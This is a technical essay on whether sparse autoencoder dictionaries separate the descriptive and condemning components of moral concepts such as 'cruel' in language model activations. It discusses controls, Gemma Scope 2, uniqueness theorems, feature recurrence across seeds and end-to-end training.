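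The features' directions can show shared components that their firing rates can't. Suppose A's direction is 0.8**d** + 0.6**v**, B's is 0.98**d** + 0.20**v**, and C's is **v**. The cosine similarity between A and C is 0.60, so a threshold of 0.7 would miss C.

Suppose the activation on a typical condemned case contains 8 units of suffering and 6 of condemnation. A reproduces this by firing at 10. In the larger dictionary, B must fire at about 8.2 to supply the suffering, which also adds 1.6 units of condemnation. C supplies the other 4.4. Although B looks almost purely descriptive, it therefore contributes about a quarter of the condemnation. On a neutral use, B would add about 1.6 units of condemnation that the activation doesn't contain.

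Researchers could check this by removing C's contribution while the model reads the passage, then asking whether the prisoner suffered and whether the guard did wrong. If C is a separate evaluative component that the model uses, only the second answer should change much. They would need to ask both questions, because a change in the second answer wouldn't by itself show that C is separate. When Zhang and colleagues added directions for general categories such as fruit to a model's activations, the model became more likely to name the category, but directions for individual members had the same typical effect.

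### Controls

Suppose the score for cruelty rises from 5 for the best pair in the smaller dictionary to 70 in the larger one. The higher score might reflect something that SAEs do with any concept that shares a component with others, so researchers should run the same test on concepts with no evaluation in them. They could use ordinary parent-child pairs such as "dog" and "spaniel". "Puppy", "kitten", "calf" and "foal" might be an even better comparison, because they share youth as vices share badness, and each adds its own description.

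If these non-evaluative concepts also rise by about 60 points, the result is evidence about how dictionaries treat shared components in general, not about morality in particular. If they typically rise by 10, the difference needs explaining. It could still be due to unpleasantness rather than moral condemnation, so it would also be useful to test words like "stench", which are negative but not moral.

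Randomized siblings provide another control. To show that C represents badness in general, we would check that it fires on cruelty's siblings, such as greed, cowardice and arrogance. But C might fire on these only because it fires on almost everything. Zhang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by replacing the true members of each family with members of other families and repeating the calculation 500 times. None of the random groups matched the real result on either of their main measures, which gives *p* = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws. A different measure at one of the same layers failed the test, with *p* = 0.108.

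Zhang and colleagues also finalized their measures on 50 families from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, before testing them on new families. Researchers could likewise set all the thresholds for the cruelty test using half of the vices, then apply them unchanged to the rest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their random groups don't match the real ones in word frequency, position in the hierarchy and similarity of wording all at once. Frequency is especially important because it affects whether a concept has its own feature.

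### What the possible results would support

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fused in small dictionaries, split by component in large ones, at every reasonable L0 | The activations contain description and condemnation as separate directions, and larger dictionaries recover them | Whether the description fits exactly the cruel acts (Hare) or is broader (Elstein and Hurka) |
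| Split into kinds of cruelty that each include condemnation | Ordinary feature splitting | Whether the model represents the parts separately, since sparse training favours fused features anyway |
| Fused at low L0 and separate at high L0, whatever the size | Tight sparsity causes the fusion | Which L0 is right for this concept |
| Separate in small dictionaries and fused in large ones | Larger dictionaries combine the parts so that fewer features fire | Whether the model also uses the combination |
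| A badness feature fires on fraud but not on condemned cruelty | Absorption | How much condemnation the cruelty feature supplies instead |
| Fused at every size and L0, with no distinction in the activations either | One representation of cruelty at this layer | Whether other layers separate the parts, and whether the concept has parts |
| Cruelty and the non-evaluative controls behave alike | A general fact about SAEs | Whether thick concepts are special in any way |

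The results could also differ between concepts. If the parts separated for "generous" but not for "cruel", that would be compatible with the linguistic evidence that people can take back praise more easily than blame.

### Which dictionaries to use

Gemma Scope 2 is the most suitable public resource. For each of the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues chose four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. In the 4-billion-parameter model, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Each chosen layer has 12 SAEs for the main activations, one for every combination of dictionary size and target L0. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out that the medium-sparsity dictionaries exist only for some layers, so a test with the full range of dictionaries has to use the four chosen layers.

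The release also includes SAEs of one size and L0 that differ only in their random starting point. If the separation score varies as much between these as it does between sizes, we shouldn't attribute the difference to size. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends the 64,000- and 256,000-feature dictionaries for general use and explains where to find each one's exact L0, which can differ from the target.

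Gemma Scope 2 has two drawbacks for this test. McDougall and colleagues trained its SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, which encourages the dictionary to keep its general features. A badness feature that stays active on cruelty could therefore result from this loss, and might not appear in ordinary SAEs. Also, the highest target L0 is 150, which may be too low. *Sparse but Wrong* puts the best value for Gemma 2 2B at around 200, or perhaps 250 to 300 for SAEs with a separate threshold for each feature, like those in Gemma Scope 2. The best value for Gemma 3 could be different, but parts of cruelty that share a feature at 150 might still have separate features at 250.

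Bloom's GPT-2 series would be a useful comparison because its SAEs have no Matryoshka loss. Their L0 hardly varies, though, so they can't show whether tight sparsity causes a fused feature. GPT-2 Small may also be too weak to distinguish a neutral use of "cruel" from a condemning one. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries also lack the Matryoshka loss, and they were trained on Gemma 2, a much stronger model. Ideally, someone would train a few more SAEs on one of the Gemma 3 layers, without the Matryoshka loss and with L0s up to about 300.

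## Is any one dictionary the right decomposition?

Suppose someone runs this test and finds a fused cruelty feature in a dictionary of 16,000 features, but separate features for suffering and badness in a dictionary of 256,000. They might conclude that the larger dictionary has found the real parts of the model's representation, or that the two dictionaries divide up the same activations in different ways and there is no fact about whether the model has one feature for cruelty or two. The first conclusion assumes that some decomposition is privileged, meaning correct regardless of dictionary size and training method.

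Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides further). Their stitching experiments showed that small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, their 1,536-feature GPT-2 dictionary has a "make sure" feature that the 768-feature one lacks. On text where that feature fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger one. Their meta-SAE suggests that large dictionaries aren't atomic, since it breaks down features such as the one for Einstein into several others.

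The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness, because a direction can be close to a sum of other directions even if the model never computes it from them. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models, using dictionaries of at most 98,304 features. They leave open whether canonical units exist.

A dictionary could count as the right one because it minimizes a training loss we have reason to trust, because its features recur however we train it, or because the network computes with those features. A dictionary can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. A dictionary that minimizes a badly chosen loss is still a bad one, and features can recur in every training run because all the runs share the same bias. The network might also use a direction that no standard dictionary contains.

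### The case for a unique decomposition

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues published the most developed argument that one dictionary is privileged. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list of *M*, which they call atomic features. They also assume that the features' directions differ enough for the sum to determine which ones are active and how strongly. They then ask whether another dictionary could reproduce every activation exactly.

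Their uniqueness theorem implies that no other dictionary can do so with a maximum of fewer than *K* active features, or with the same *M* and *K*. A dictionary with fewer than *M* features would need at least 2*K* active features on some inputs. For example, if the atomic dictionary has 100,000 features and uses at most 50 at once, a dictionary with 99,999 features would sometimes need 100 or more.

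The theorem assumes that atomic features exist and doesn't prove it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion is so strong that someone might reject the assumption because of it. An atomic feature also needn't be conceptually simple. If a model has a direction for cruelty that isn't composed of directions for suffering and badness, cruelty is itself an atomic feature, so a unique decomposition wouldn't necessarily favour separabilists.

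The theorem also requires that, for any *K* features, some inputs activate only those features, with strengths that don't all fall within a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. For cruelty, this means that some inputs must contain the description without any condemnation, and that the ratio between the two must vary where both are present. If "cruel" always came with as much condemnation as description, all these cases would lie on a single slice, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Three fixed ratios would give three slices, which still wouldn't meet the requirement, but a continuous range of ratios would.

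This requirement depends on which inputs are possible, even if they are rare. People can discuss which moves count as cruel in a game without condemning anyone, and they can condemn cruelty more or less harshly. Cruelty might therefore meet the requirement even though nearly every use of the word condemns someone.

Learning a dictionary from data is harder, because real dictionaries may have far fewer than *M* features and only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle implies that such a dictionary still contains the most prevalent atomic features, provided that it uses the right number of active features. A dictionary of size *m* is certain to recover feature *i*, to a chosen accuracy, if

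$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active, the sum covers every feature less common than the *m*-th, and *C* is a constant independent of *m* and *M*. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and more features meet the condition. A feature that meets it at one size also meets it at every larger size.

The guarantee is fairly weak. For instance, if a feature's prevalence falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

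This result requires that, for any two atomic features, the second be absent from at least some fixed share of the inputs where the first is present. If 5% of uses of "cruel" are neutral, that share can be at most 5%. The constant *C* presumably grows as the share shrinks, since nothing could separate two features that always occur together. For a thick concept whose valence rarely changes, the guarantee might therefore apply only to very large dictionaries.

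Peng and colleagues give an example of why a limited vocabulary should still contain the atomic features. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and another meaning "no sidewalk", which is as many as "tree" and "sidewalk" would have taken for the original scene. But the extra word matters only if trees without sidewalks come up reasonably often. The descriptive and evaluative parts of cruelty usually occur together, like trees and sidewalks in a town where 95% of the trees have sidewalks.

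A dictionary can also keep a fused feature alongside separate features for suffering and badness, as the toy model of cruelty did when it had enough room. Peng and colleagues' definition of a dictionary excludes this solution because it doesn't allow any small group of directions to be linearly dependent, and the fused direction is a combination of the other two. This condition is sensible for the theory, because without it the same activation could have several sparse descriptions. But ordinary SAE training doesn't impose it, so only experiments can show whether real dictionaries contain such trios.

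A separate theorem covers hierarchies, where a child feature never occurs without its parent. It implies that a large enough dictionary has one feature that fires when the parent is present and one for each child. The theorem determines when these features fire but not their directions, because badness can shift between the parent's direction and the child's without changing when either fires. It also assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary enough relative to each other, which is again doubtful for badness and cruelty.

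### Why another theory predicts splitting

Dorrell's theory, published in June 2026, seems to imply the opposite, because it concludes that dictionary learning can't help splitting hierarchies. Its central condition concerns what one feature does while another is off. For two features whose directions are at an angle θ, a dictionary can be optimal only if −cos θ lies between the lowest and highest values of

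$$\frac{z_1}{\bar z_1}-1 \quad\text{on tokens where } z_2=0$$

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the strengths of the features and *z̄*₁ is the average of *z*₁ over all tokens. (This is the simplest case, in which each feature is off on some tokens.) Suppose feature 1 is for labradors and feature 2 is for dogs. Whenever the dog feature is off, the labrador feature is off too, so the expression is always −1, and cos θ has to be 1. The two features would need identical directions, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both.

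Separate features for cruelty's description and for badness can easily pass this test. Suppose the descriptive feature fires at strength 1 on one token in 1,000, so its average is 0.001. If badness is absent on even one of those tokens, such as a neutral use of "cruel" in the training text, the range runs from −1 to 999, which allows any angle.

But the condition is necessary, not sufficient. Dorrell derives another condition, which determines whether an extra feature could reduce the loss. With a penalty of 2λ per unit of strength, it could if the error on any token is longer than λ. We can apply this to the toy model, where a condemning use of "cruel" has the vector **d** + **v**. The penalty makes the separate features fire at 1 − λ instead of 1. This leaves an error of λ along each of two perpendicular directions, for a total length of 1.41λ, so another feature would reduce the loss.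 A fused feature fires at √2 − λ and leaves an error of exactly λ. A wide enough dictionary with this loss should therefore add the fused feature, however many neutral uses there are.

The two theories are compatible because they assume different kinds of sparsity. Peng and colleagues cap the number of active features and impose no penalty below the cap. If a text needs 20 features and the cap is 64, fusing suffering with badness gains nothing. Dorrell's loss penalizes every unit of feature strength on every token, so fusing them always reduces the penalty. The theories also cover different dictionary sizes. The recovery principle applies to dictionaries with fewer features than the model has, while Dorrell's strongest results concern dictionaries with more than enough features.

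The available evidence fits this explanation. Dorrell found no strict parent-child pairs in a GPT-2 SAE trained with a penalty on strength, at least on text like its training data. Peng and colleagues, whose SAEs have a cap instead, extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from their largest dictionary for one model. One chain leads from food to potatoes to hash browns. But the studies used different models, and Peng and colleagues identified pairs by correlations between activations rather than by Dorrell's strict criterion.

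If "privileged" means "best according to the training objective", then which dictionary is privileged depends on the objective chosen. A penalty on activation strength favours a fused cruelty feature, while a generous cap on the number of active features at least permits separate ones. Peng and colleagues argue that Anthropic's large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have too strong a penalty, and that the features clustered around San Francisco mix a shared atomic feature with more specific ones. They predict that such features become less similar once the dictionary is large enough. In their own SAEs, the median similarity between pairs of features for word beginnings, such as "ap" and "ad", fell from 0.144 with about 32,000 features to 0.008 with 131,072. The cap also doubled from 64 to 128, so the larger dictionary may not have been the cause.

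### Objectives that keep general features

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder to favor general features. The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues trains several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. It adds up their reconstruction errors, so the loss rises when a general feature stops firing on special cases. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary contained the first 2,048 features, the next contained the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536.

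Bussmann and colleagues use a small language model trained on children's stories to illustrate the problem. A dictionary of 300 features had one feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had a feature for each name, as well as a feature for female words without such gaps.

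On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka design had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for the same design without nesting. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Nesting might preserve a badness feature that fires on both cruel acts and tax fraud. But the researcher chooses the size of the first group, here 2,048 features, and a different size could make a different set of features general, so the method doesn't show that the hierarchy it preserves is the model's own.

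*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) imposes a hierarchy more directly. Each feature has at most one parent, and a child can fire only when its parent does. Training periodically moves inactive children to parents that need more of them. On GPT-2 small, this design had much less absorption than an ordinary SAE and about as little as a Matryoshka SAE.

Cao and colleagues also show that firing patterns alone can't identify a real parent and child. One of their features responds mainly to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but it also fires weakly whenever another feature fires on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". This makes the political feature look like a child of the time feature. They therefore also require both features' directions to resemble the direction of the child concept, which they find with a linear probe. This check would be useful for a supposed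 badness feature, which might fire weakly on cruelty for reasons unrelated to condemnation.

But a tree is a poor fit for a thick concept. If cruelty's parent is badness, the cruelty feature can't fire on a neutral use of "cruel" unless the badness feature also fires. If its parent is suffering, the feature can't fire on a cruel act that causes no suffering, such as leading a gifted young person to waste their talent. Because it can't have both parents, the design would force a choice between them, which is a question we wanted the dictionary to help answer. Cao and colleagues also report that many of the features never fire and that some pairs in the tree still fail their test of meaning.

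### Features that recur

If there were one right decomposition and training reliably found it, an SAE should learn the same features whatever random weights it started from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner in the other SAE.

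Two SAEs for Pythia-160m, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of their features. Two for the much larger Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Overlap fell with dictionary size and the number of features active at once, and rose with longer training.

Many features that didn't recur still had good labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts where the feature fires. Yet the feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing cruelty feature in one dictionary might likewise be missing from another. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a pragmatically useful decomposition, not a universal list of the features a model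 uses.

Other SAEs are much more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 42%, but they compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. They also compared several designs, as the table shows.

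| How the SAE enforces sparsity | L0 | Variance explained | Features that recur in at least 95% of runs | Features that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number of active features | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Fixed number of active features | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Fixed number of active features | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
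| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The design with a penalty on strength is the most stable, and in theory it also favours fusion most consistently. If the loss always rewards a fused cruelty feature, nearly every run may learn one, and the agreement between runs would then reflect their shared loss. Recurrence is good evidence that a feature isn't an accident of the starting weights, but it can't rule out a bias in the method.

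The table also suggests a conflict between making features reproducible and separating description from condemnation. A higher L0 should reduce the pressure to fuse the two, but with a fixed number of active features, it also makes features less likely to recur. The most reproducible dictionary could therefore be the one that least separates the description in cruelty from the condemnation.

Stability does have some value as a test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still got high scores for their labels. In the trained model, removing a random sample of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable features were also more likely to mention fragments of words (38.9%, against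 11.3% for stable ones).

This is mildly reassuring for cruelty, because a real cruelty feature responds to meaning rather than spelling. But unstable features fire less often on average (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), and the Gemma 2 cruelty feature fires rarely even compared with other features in its dictionary.

Features that differed between runs still spanned largely the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 underlying features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. A feature they learned for the plane had a match in only about a quarter of the other runs, but the features for the plane together spanned similar spaces from run to run.

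Harshness, cruelty, brutality and sadism could be in this situation if the model represents them as different mixtures of **d** and **v**. One training run might divide the plane spanned by **d** and **v** into suffering and badness, and another might divide it into mild and extreme cruelty. The plane would then be privileged, but no pair of directions within it would be. We could say that the model represents two dimensions of variation, but not that one is the description and the other the evaluation. This would happen only if several features shared the plane. If **d** and **v** were alone in it and each often occurred without the other, an SAE should be able to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

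Peng and colleagues tested recurrence differently, by varying the dictionary size. They studied two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. For each feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary, they checked whether all five larger dictionaries had a feature whose direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This was true of 72.6% of features for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model. When they compared activations instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

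These figures are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. A feature from a small dictionary has many more possible matches in a large one, and small dictionaries mostly contain common features, which tend to recur across seeds as well. Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that the SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the overlap was at most 15%.

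Some general features, like the one for words that begin with "a", disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. If this happened to a general badness feature, someone who stopped at an intermediate size would wrongly conclude that larger dictionaries always break it up. But the features did not disappear when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, so their low L0 was probably responsible.

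These results may not carry over to a language model's activations at single tokens. An embedding model represents a whole text with one vector, which combines the cruelty in one sentence with whatever the other sentences praise or condemn. So the ratio of description to condemnation probably varies more than it does at the word "cruel", which makes the theory's assumptions easier to satisfy. Peng and colleagues suggest language model activations as a natural next step.

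### Features that the network uses

A feature can lower the loss and recur in every run without much affecting what the model does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. They replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and penalized the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones. They kept the usual penalty on feature strength but dropped the penalty for errors in reconstructing the activations.

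The resulting SAE used an average of 27.5 active features per token, compared with 69.4 for an ordinary SAE that degraded the model's predictions about as much. The average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was also 0.17 lower, which suggests less splitting. If so, an ordinary SAE uses many of its features for distinctions that have little effect on next-token predictions.

The activations in later layers differed considerably from the original ones, so the model may have been reaching the right output through a different computation. Braun and colleagues reduced this problem by also penalizing errors in the later layers, which raised the average number of active features to 36.8. They report that the features of the purely end-to-end version weren't robust across random seeds. So a dictionary can do well by the standard of use even when its features are unstable.

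For cruelty, end-to-end training would discard distinctions that have no effect on the next token. The model might use **d** to predict words about injuries and **v** to predict words about blame. The dictionary would then have to preserve both, but it could do so in a fused feature. When "cruel" is used to condemn, a feature along **d** + **v** reproduces the activation exactly, so the output doesn't change, and the penalty on strength is still lower than for two features. End-to-end training therefore keeps the incentive to fuse, even though it changes what counts as an error.

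To show that the model uses the parts separately, researchers would need to find later computations that depend on one part but not the other. For instance, changing **v** might alter whether the model recommends punishment without altering its account of the victim's injuries. The same model might also use the combination, for example in a computation that chooses the word "cruel" only when the model represents both suffering and badness.

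### Counting cruelty as one feature, two or many

The number of features a sparse autoencoder learns for cruelty depends on its training setup as well as on the model. If training penalizes how strongly features activate, the number depends on dictionary size. A small dictionary may have only a general feature for bad traits, a larger one a single feature for cruelty that fuses suffering and badness, and a still larger one many fused features for different kinds of cruelty. If training instead sets a generous cap on the number of active features and the data varies enough, the autoencoder might learn two features, one for suffering and one for badness.

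Counting only what recurs across dictionaries would make the count depend less on any one of them. If a fused feature recurs across seeds, sizes and designs, including designs that don't reward fusion, we can reasonably count cruelty as one feature. If only a plane recurs, we can count dimensions but not features. If features for specific kinds of cruelty recur in large dictionaries and the general feature also survives, we would have to count the general feature as well as the many specific ones.

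If we count features by how the model uses them, the number depends on what the model is doing. The count could be two when the model answers questions about harm and blame, and one when the model chooses between "cruel" and "unkind". It could also differ between layers.

Counting also requires a rule for matching features to a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and counts a group of features as representing it if the inputs on which they all fire are exactly that set. With ReLU features, this is possible only if the smallest convex region containing all the concept's cases neither contains nor touches any other cases. Suppose a surgeon who operates without anaesthetic isn't cruel but lies, in activation space, between a torturer and someone who teases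 a sensitive friend. Any group of features that all fire on the two cruel acts would then all fire on the surgery too.

A larger dictionary can't remove this obstacle, but it can get around it with one feature for teasing and another for torture that together cover the cruel cases. This would be a geometric version of shapelessness, the idea behind many defences of McDowell's argument that nothing non-evaluative unites the cruel acts. It would also be a reason, unrelated to reducing the sparsity penalty, to count many features. Nobody has shown that cruel acts are arranged this way, and the result doesn't apply to SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, because the firing regions of those features needn't be convex.

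Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. Someone searching for posts about cruelty to animals needs a narrow feature, and it doesn't matter whether its direction also contains condemnation. But getting a model to describe a villain's crimes without moralizing requires reducing the condemnation while leaving the description alone. The right dictionary for that task is one with a feature that has this effect when switched off, regardless of the dictionary's size or whether the feature recurs in other runs.

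Choosing the dictionary size to suit the task works less well when the task is to find out whether description and evaluation are separate in the model. With enough dictionaries to choose from, a separabilist could probably find one that splits cruelty into a descriptive feature and an evaluative one, and an inseparabilist could probably find one that combines them in a single feature. To avoid this kind of selection, researchers would have to choose the dictionaries before looking at the cruelty features and report the results for all of them.
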